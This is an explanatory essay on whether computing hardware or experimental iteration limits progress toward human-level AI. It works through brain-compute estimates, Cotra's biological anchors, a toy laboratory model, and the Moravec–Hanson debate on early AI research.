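# Whether hardware or experimental iteration is the binding constraint on reaching human-level AI

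## What would it mean for hardware or experiments to hold back human-level AI?

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Forecasters disagree about what is holding it back. Some, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, have argued that progress follows the power of the available computers, and that human-level AI will come once computers are powerful and cheap enough. Others think the main constraint is trial and error, because researchers have to build early systems, watch them fail and work out why, which takes time even on excellent computers.

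Forecasters who think hardware is the constraint can estimate a date for human-level AI by extending the curve of computing power. Nobody publishes a similar curve for experiments, so forecasters who think iteration is the constraint have to guess how many more attempts are needed and how long each will take.

### Computing power and its three uses

AI researchers call computing power "compute". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines it as covering specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them, but people also use the word for the amount of calculation the chips do. That amount is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers measure the size of a job, such as training one model, in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

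Training compute is used to make a model: software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for instance when a customer asks it a question. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) note that companies also use a great deal of compute before the final training run, which produces a named model. This compute goes to trial runs of various sizes, artificial training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23 and 12 per cent.

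Experiment compute, the compute used for trial runs of research ideas, is part of the remainder. Outsiders can't say exactly how large a part, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips.

### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text were ordered from easy to hard. She picks a way to measure the gain, then writes and debugs the code. She trains two small models that differ only in the order of their training text, and waits for the results. If the ordered text helps, she will probably repeat the experiment at ten times the size, since many tricks that work on small models fail on large ones. If it makes no difference, she may drop the idea, or suspect a bug and go back to the code.

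In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the eight researchers interviewed described their work as this kind of loop, from hypothesis to experiment to result and back to a new hypothesis. They spent relatively little time coming up with ideas and a lot of time coding and debugging. One had spent at least a month on variants of a single component. AI systems have since taken on much of that labour, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how researchers divide their time now, but the steps in the loop are the same.

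*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a simplified version of the research loop. One AI system, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. Another, the Coder, programs it, runs it on a single chip and writes a report, which the Researcher uses to design the next experiment. The pair continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Only one experiment runs at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning from results, from a bigger cluster of chips, which only allows more experiments in each round.

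### Four different shortages

Someone who says that AI is waiting for hardware, or for experiments, might have any of these claims in mind:

- There is too little hardware to train or run a human-level system. The calculation is too big for any machine that exists or that anyone can afford.
- There is too little hardware to test enough ideas. The finished system might fit on today's machines, but nobody knows how to build it, and the search for a method needs more trial runs than the chips allow.
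- Each test takes too long, whatever the hardware. Researchers can't choose the next trial sensibly until the current one ends.
- There are too few good ideas, or too few people able to test them. Chips sit idle, or run trials that teach nobody much.

One way to distinguish these claims is to imagine that someone found a complete and correct recipe for human-level AI tomorrow. If the machines are too small for the system itself, nobody could use the recipe. Under any of the other claims, somebody could start building immediately, because the recipe would supply the missing knowledge.

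Suppose instead that the world had a hundred times as many chips as it does now, each as fast as current ones. There would be enough to run a very large system and to clear any backlog of untested ideas. The extra chips would do much less for a laboratory whose every trial depends on the one before, and they would not help a laboratory with no ideas worth trying.

When a laboratory has a queue of ideas waiting to be tested, either hardware or experiments could be called the constraint. Someone could name hardware because more chips would clear the queue, or experiments because the laboratory is short of test results. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the laboratory and still disagree about which constraint is holding it back.

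Interview answers also mix limited hardware with slow experiments. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports conversations with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each colleague had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main remaining limit on progress, and Forethought filed this answer under "compute as the main bottleneck". But one of the five was talking about a backlog of experiments waiting for machines. More chips would shorten that backlog, but not a run that has to take three weeks. Forethought's summary lists limited compute for large experiments and the time experiments need as separate bottlenecks. Conversations with five people from the interviewers' own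 networks can't settle which of the two matters more.

### A toy laboratory

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most, while more of the others would add little. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a careful researcher may need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. Inputs are complements if each is of little use alone, as with research ideas and the chips needed to test them. Economists express these relations in a formula called a production function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted one to data from four AI companies and found either strong substitutes or strong complements, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

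Serial time is time that nobody can save by working in parallel, because each step needs the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. Somebody has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds, and extra engineers with today's tools can't eliminate those rounds. Trammell argues that AI experiments are similar. More chips let a company run more of them at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

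A hypothetical laboratory's staff produce 40 ideas a month that are worth trying, but it has only enough chips for 25 trials, so 15 ideas go untested. Each trial takes ten days and each round of trials builds on the last, so the laboratory can run three rounds a month, with eight or nine trials in parallel in each.

Suppose also that one trial in ten works, and that a round with at least one success moves the project forward one step, from which the next round starts. The chance that all eight trials in a round fail is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so a round succeeds 57 per cent of the time. Over a month of 25 trials, the laboratory can expect about 1.8 steps.

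| Change to the laboratory | Trials a month | Rounds a month | Expected steps a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Twice the staff | 25 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Twice the chips | 40 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Twice the staff and twice the chips | 50 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Same chips, with twice as many on each trial to halve its length | 25 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Same number of chips, each twice as fast | 40 | 6 | 3.0 |

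Doubling the staff raises the number of ideas to 80 a month but adds no trials, so the backlog of untested ideas grows by 55 a month instead of 15. The laboratory gains only if someone can pick the 25 most promising ideas from the 80. Some of the new ideas will also repeat old ones, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

If the laboratory doubles its chips, it can run 50 trials but has only 40 ideas to test, so its staff become the bottleneck. If it doubles its staff as well, it can use all 50 trials. But with three rounds of trials a month, it can never make more than three steps in that time, however many people and chips it adds. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) criticize models of AI progress that set no such limit, because even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to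 finish.

Speed is a difficult case because the laboratory can increase it in two ways. It can spread each trial over twice as many of its existing chips. If the work divides perfectly, which it may not in practice, each trial takes five days and the month has six rounds, but the total number of trials stays at 25. The laboratory can also buy chips that run twice as fast. Each trial then takes half as long and frees its chips sooner, so the laboratory gets both more rounds and more trials. If progress jumped after the purchase, the jump alone would not show whether the laboratory had needed more trials or faster ones.

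*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking managers of real laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The manager of the toy laboratory would say that doubling researchers adds nothing, doubling compute adds about 30 per cent, and doubling both adds about 40 per cent. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, as expected of complements. The question leaves out speed, though, and this manager would prefer the faster chips to any of the three changes.

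Which constraint binds depends heavily on how good the ideas are. Suppose the staff get better at choosing ideas, so that one trial in three works instead of one in ten. The same laboratory now makes 2.9 steps a month. Doubling the chips raises that only to 3.0, because nearly every round already succeeds, while halving the length of each trial on the same chips raises it to 4.9. The binding constraint has moved from the number of trials to the wait for their results, even though the hardware hasn't changed. The more often someone expects promising ideas to work, the more reason they have to worry about waiting rather than chips. Some of the argument about hardware is probably a disagreement about how often such ideas work.

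A real laboratory also runs experiments of many sizes at once, so the binding constraint can differ between projects in the same lab. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, while large ones depend much more on hardware.

### How the constraint moves

The binding constraint can also change from decade to decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that researchers in the 1990s had some pretty good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly, so compute was the bottleneck. He thinks compute is no longer obviously the bottleneck for research. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models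 are based, used no more than 64. Sutskever grants that more compute still helps anyone who wants to build the very best system.

This view is convenient for Sutskever, whose company has less money for chips than its largest rivals. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, made the good objection that the transformer won people over as researchers tried it at larger and larger sizes, not when it had been run on only 64 chips. Sutskever agreed with that account. Developing an idea and showing once that it works may take little compute, but finding out which of fifty such ideas will hold up at full size may take a lot.

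AI systems have since begun to change the mix themselves. OpenAI (2026) reported in its GPT-5.6 announcement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, which means running models that write code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. In the toy laboratory, such models would add to the 40 ideas a month and get each one ready for testing sooner, but they would also use chips that could otherwise run the 25 trials.

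## How much computing power does human-level AI need?

Running a finished AI system takes far less compute than training it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. Classifying one picture takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP, but training the program took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. (10¹⁰ is a 1 followed by ten zeros. Each extra zero is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.) So the world could have enough computing power to run a human-level system but not nearly enough to train one.

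Nobody has yet built a human-level system and measured what it uses. Nearly all the estimates therefore start from the human brain.

### Compute to run a human-level system

Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to match a piece of brain tissue. He needed tissue whose work a program could already do, so he chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he describes its output as a million detections of edges or movement, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

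The brain fills about 1,500 cubic centimetres, and Moravec estimated that it is roughly 100,000 times the size of the retina. If matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS and all brain tissue computes as densely, matching the whole brain takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second).

Moravec checked this figure against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as strange as chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would sound just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his figure.

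In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same space. He also preferred counting neurons to comparing volumes. The retina has about 10⁸ neurons and the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹², so by that measure the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but this looks like a slip, since a smaller ratio would make the figure too large.

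Sandberg based his own estimate on cortical columns, groups of around 100 neurons that he treated as single units. He put their number at about 10⁸. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links, and if each link carries 100 signals a second, the cortex handles 10¹⁶ signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same resources. He granted that the retina might be unusually dense, since vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough to let light through, in which case his figure would be too high. But the rest of the brain, which does not have to be thin, might have evolved better designs, and his figure would then be too low. He saw little use in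 counting signals, because a clumsy design can use many of them to produce a simple result.

Moravec was right that a program need not imitate every signal. But his method works only if the robot vision programs of the 1990s did everything a retina does, and they may not have. Carlsmith notes that some later deep neural network models of retinal cells point to higher estimates of the computing power needed, though he considers them weak evidence.

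The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both approaches to set a range in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). For the high end, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher, and might be much lower because the brain seems to send many redundant signals. For the low end, he used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴.

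The computing power needed also depends on how much biological detail a copy of the brain must include. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom looked at the Blue Brain project, which was modelling individual neurons, including their shapes and ion channels. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail, in real time, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Carlsmith made a much longer study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms, roughly as Sandberg and Bostrom did. The second scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The fourth, which he treated only briefly, is based on how much information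 the brain can move around.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggested that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He was estimating what would be sufficient, so a program that works quite differently from a brain might need less. He also stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

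When he wrote, a V100 chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, a common chip in AI data centres in 2026, can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI companies often use.

| Estimate for running a brain's worth of computation | Operations per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.05 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
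| Sandberg | 10¹⁶ | 5 |
| Bostrom, upper end | 10¹⁷ | 50 |
| Bostrom, at Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |
| Carlsmith, under 10 per cent chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 500,000 |

The last column is optimistic because chips rarely reach their rated speed and need enough memory and fast enough connections. Even so, one chip provides 20 times Moravec's figure, and the largest data centres, with hundreds of thousands of chips, come close to the highest figure in the table.

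Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure about two decades ago. In October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This counts against any forecast that human-level AI will arrive as soon as one machine is fast enough. Moravec, however, tied his forecast to when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He blamed AI's decades of slow progress on the cheap, weak machines its researchers had to use, and he didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do the work of one person.

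If these estimates are anywhere near right, someone who had the software for human-level AI could already run at least a few copies, so a lack of hardware to run it no longer explains why it doesn't exist. But Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and creating it with today's methods requires training.

### Compute to train one

AI companies train a model on far more hardware than it needs to run, whereas a person learns and works with the same brain. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, runs on a medium-sized computer, but training it on one would have taken tens to hundreds of years. Moravec had expected something like this. He imagined factories training robot software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copying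 the result into every robot.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of the compute needed for training. "Transformative AI" (TAI) means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost all the tasks of a remote worker, which is close to human-level AI. She estimated how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, allowing researchers a few years to adapt them. Her six hypotheses compare this training with different biological quantities, which she called anchors, and she weighted each hypothesis by how likely she thought it was.

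The lifetime anchor compares training an AI to a person growing up. Cotra assumed that the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a person takes 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra then raised this to 10²⁷, an adjustment she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI models learn from much more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that babies may be born with knowledge that a model has to learn. Finally, she reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already, so she raised her median to 10²⁸.

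For the three neural network anchors, she imagined scaling up the neural networks of 2020 until they did about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. The total is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP. D is the number of examples the model has to learn from. It grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which Cotra expected to be about 3 × 10¹⁴. H, which she called the effective horizon length, is the length of each example in seconds of experience. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

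Cotra was least sure of H, the horizon. A language model that guesses the next word can be marked right or wrong immediately, so H is about a second. A model learning how to pick up a new profession might need months or years of experience for each example. But a long task does not always need a long horizon. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

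She therefore split the neural network hypothesis into three versions by horizon length. With a short horizon, typically 32 seconds, one example takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training on about 3 × 10¹³ examples takes 10³¹ FLOP in total. Her median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for a medium horizon of about nine hours and 10³⁸ FLOP for a long horizon of about a year.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA, which gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Evolution searched for compact instructions from which a brain can grow, rather than setting every connection separately, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network any time soon.

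The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra assumed 10²¹ worm-like creatures alive at any one time, each computing at 10⁴ FLOP/s, over 10¹⁶ seconds. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight, 30 per cent, and the lifetime anchor the least, 5 per cent. She reserved 10 per cent for the chance that even the evolution figure is too low. These weights are judgements, and she expected others to choose differently. She then added forecasts of chip prices, spending and better methods to estimate when somebody could afford the training. The result, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her work, was about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47 per cent chance before 2050.

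In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, not because she had found a new way to count the operations in a brain. She now thought that a model that automates most AI research would speed up everything that follows, and that such a model could be smaller than one that does all remote work and could learn from shorter examples.

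Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which lets AI speed up its own development, moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Most of that last change came from methods improving much faster than Cotra had assumed, and she said she had researched that rate very little. So a forecast can be off by 20 years even if its estimate of the required compute is correct.

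### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this kind of forecast can't work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary conversation between himself, Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. His main argument is that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is very little help in estimating how much the other needs. He compares such forecasts to predicting that human-level AI would arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain runs on about that much. The compute a task needs depends on the method, and in his view nobody who lacks the method can work out the amount from biology.

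Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover methods that need less computing power long before anyone could afford the amounts in Cotra's larger estimates. He therefore thought her dates were probably too late, and he separately doubted the method she used to reach them.

The conversation opens with Moravec predicting strong AI for around 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. This is a little unfair, because the book's projection was about hardware. Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2010, and $1,000 home machines to match that speed about twenty years later. The book does help Yudkowsky in another way, though, because ten years later Moravec's estimate of the computing power required had risen tenfold.

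Defenders of the anchors reply that the anchors still limit the plausible range. Natural selection produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with some understanding should be able to do it with less computation. Cotra gave a 90 per cent chance that the evolution figure or less would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance for the long-horizon figure or less. Epoch AI argues that the date when training one giant model becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, because such training is an unusually brute-force way to get it. At the bottom of the range, it would be surprising if a system with less computing power than an insect could do human-level work.

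The reply is reasonable, but the upper limit is less certain than it looks. Cotra counted the computation inside animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. She also based her 90 per cent figure on the assumption that researchers would have whatever training environments they needed.

The range also spans 17 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. A forecaster can spread probability across all of them, but can't tell from the limits alone whether chips or ideas are scarce in a particular decade. That requires the middle of Cotra's range to be about right, and Cotra estimated the middle by scaling up the networks of 2020, the step Yudkowsky trusted least.

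So far that step has held up fairly well. Alexander argues that no new paradigm has replaced the kind of model Cotra described, and that progress has mostly kept following compute and gradual improvements in method. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

### The training runs of 2026

The leading AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in April 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Alexander cites growth in training compute of 3.6 times a year. If that rate has continued since PaLM, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting from GPT-3, which used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, gives 4 × 10²⁶. The true figure could easily differ from either estimate by a factor of a few, but that is small compared with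 the gaps between the anchors.

Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison must account for improvements since then. Alexander puts the improvement at threefold each year, which compounds to a factor of more than 1,000 since mid-2020. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. Forecasters call this adjusted amount effective compute.

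| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | How many times larger than a 10²⁷ FLOP run | How many times larger than 10³⁰ effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10 | already passed |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 10,000 | 10 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 million | 3,000 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 100 billion | 100 million |
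| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion | 100 billion |

PaLM had already used more than the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human upbringing, and the largest runs of 2026 use about a thousand times that amount. PaLM was far from human-level, so the methods of 2022 learned much less efficiently than a child does. A better method might still need only 10²⁴ FLOP, as a child does, though a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. If researchers could give a machine an equally good start and an equally good way of learning, companies would have had enough hardware to train it since at least 2022. That possibility supports the view that what's missing is knowledge.

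The short-horizon anchor is harder to judge. Alexander considers it ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they aren't human-level. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By November 2026, METR found that the best public models could do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples it learns from. Language models get much of their ability from predicting the next word, which is about the shortest example possible. If they can now do a day's work, short examples may teach longer skills quite well, a possibility Cotra raised herself. It's unclear how much of this ability comes from short examples, because models are later trained on longer tasks, whose typical length companies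 don't publish. Even so, METR's results could support the short-horizon anchor just as well as count against it.

The size of the hardware shortfall therefore depends heavily on which anchor is right. By Alexander's figures, effective compute has been growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that rate, it would reach the short-horizon median in about one year and the medium-horizon median in four to five. If the long-horizon anchor is right, training compute should remain the binding constraint for considerably longer.

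Cotra's figures also cover only a single training run and leave out the trial runs that come before it. A company could therefore have enough chips to train a human-level system once, but too few for the trial runs needed to work out how to train it.

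## Did early AI research wait for faster computers?

Brain-based estimates suggest how big a computer human-level AI might need, but they can't show that AI improves whenever its computers do. Moravec used history to argue that it does. He claimed that AI research made almost no progress for thirty years because its computers barely got faster, and that it began to advance in the 1990s when researchers got faster ones.

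### One MIPS from 1960 to 1990

Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's count, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to run on throughout, because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
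| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Military funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and the number of research groups later grew. In *Power and Presence*, a web summary of one of his book chapters, Moravec (1998) noted that the money available fell as fast as the price of computing. By 1990 researchers had no cheaper machine to move to, so falling prices finally gave them faster computers. A typical program had 30 MIPS (million instructions per second) by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

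Moravec thought results followed quickly once faster computers arrived. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In the late 1980s, programs running at about 10 MIPS could read most printed text using rules written by programmers. Programs running at 100 MIPS later learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand spoken words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years.

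Sphinx II also needed hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers, so processor speed wasn't the only thing that had changed.

Chess is better evidence because chess programmers kept getting faster computers when other AI researchers did not. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from a beginner's rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

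But looking further ahead helps more reliably in chess than in most problems. In the commentary Hanson opened, the computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch pointed out that Go was much harder to handle this way, and everyday thinking harder still. He also recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but had produced little.

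### Whose computer sets the pace?

In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which computers he meant. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest machine available to any AI researcher, the speed of a typical workstation doesn't matter, and Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had access to a much larger machine. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, supercomputers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990.

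Moravec replied that the few million dollars spent on AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. This is hard to reconcile with his own history, in which AI centres had machines worth millions of dollars each. His claim that nearly all the supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers is more convincing. He added that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power.

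In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made the Connection Machine, and rewrote a robot mapping program half a dozen ways for a model with 4,096 processors. The processors lost so much time passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have been as fast. In his experience, special machines took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary ones had caught up.

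Other researchers got much more out of such machines when running backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the strength of its connections. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, reported processing 180 million connections a second on a larger model. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) reached 900 million on IBM's experimental GF11, with only 356 of its 566 processors working. Each connection takes at least a multiplication and an addition, so the GF11 was doing well over a billion operations a second, more than a thousand times the power of Moravec's typical machine.

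A few AI researchers did have large computers during the freeze, but no breakthrough followed. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, said in a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, that people did use it for neural networks but it was thousands of times too slow. If he is right, computer size did matter, but even the largest machines weren't large enough. However, he was speaking with hindsight, and his estimate of the shortfall, "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million", is too vague to test.

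Moravec agreed that pooling computers would help in theory. Taking the computers from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving them to the other 1 per cent would multiply each remaining site's power by 100. He called this a seven-year advantage, since computers were then doubling in power every year. During the freeze, when doubling took nearer two years, the same gain would have equalled about twelve years of progress in hardware. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson answered that this would still leave a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers, so each would have ten times as much. By Moravec's own logic, progress should speed up.

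Hanson's second objection was to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought these fields needed more computing power. They worked instead on problems where they thought progress was limited by how many facts people had put into the program. If so, Moravec had shown only that progress follows hardware in the fields where researchers already expected it to.

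Moravec thought those researchers had made a "giant mistake". He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that matching it takes trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether collecting that knowledge might itself be a bottleneck, regardless of progress in hardware.

Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would certainly appear if a few researchers suddenly had computers that could perform 100 trillion operations a second, his estimate for a human brain. He also expected bigger AI systems to need far more experimentation and data than anyone had yet gathered. He still thought that computing power was limiting the pace of progress in 1998. This is a weaker claim than his article made, because it holds only while hardware grows slowly enough for ideas and data to keep up.

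### Ten researchers or a thousand

A few days later Moravec quantified his intuition. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that a 100 MIPS computer with support costs the same, and that the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI would require 100 million MIPS, a million times the power of that computer. A million is about 2²⁰, so ordinary machines would reach that power after 20 doublings, which Moravec called year 20.

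He then imagined dismissing researchers and buying better computers for those who stayed. Each doubling of a researcher's computer saves a year.

| Researchers | Spent on each one's computer per year | AI arrives, by Moravec's figures | AI arrives if saved salaries also buy computers | Years of research work by Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Year 20 | Year 20 | 20,000 |
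| 500 | $200,000 | Year 19 | Year 18.4 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | Year 17 | Year 16.1 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | Year 14 | Year 12.4 | 140 |

Moravec's figures redistribute only the $100 million a year already spent on machines and leave out the salaries of the people dismissed. Spending those on computers as well would at most double the machine budget, so it would save no more than another year. (His own figure for the last row comes to 13.4, which he rounded up.)

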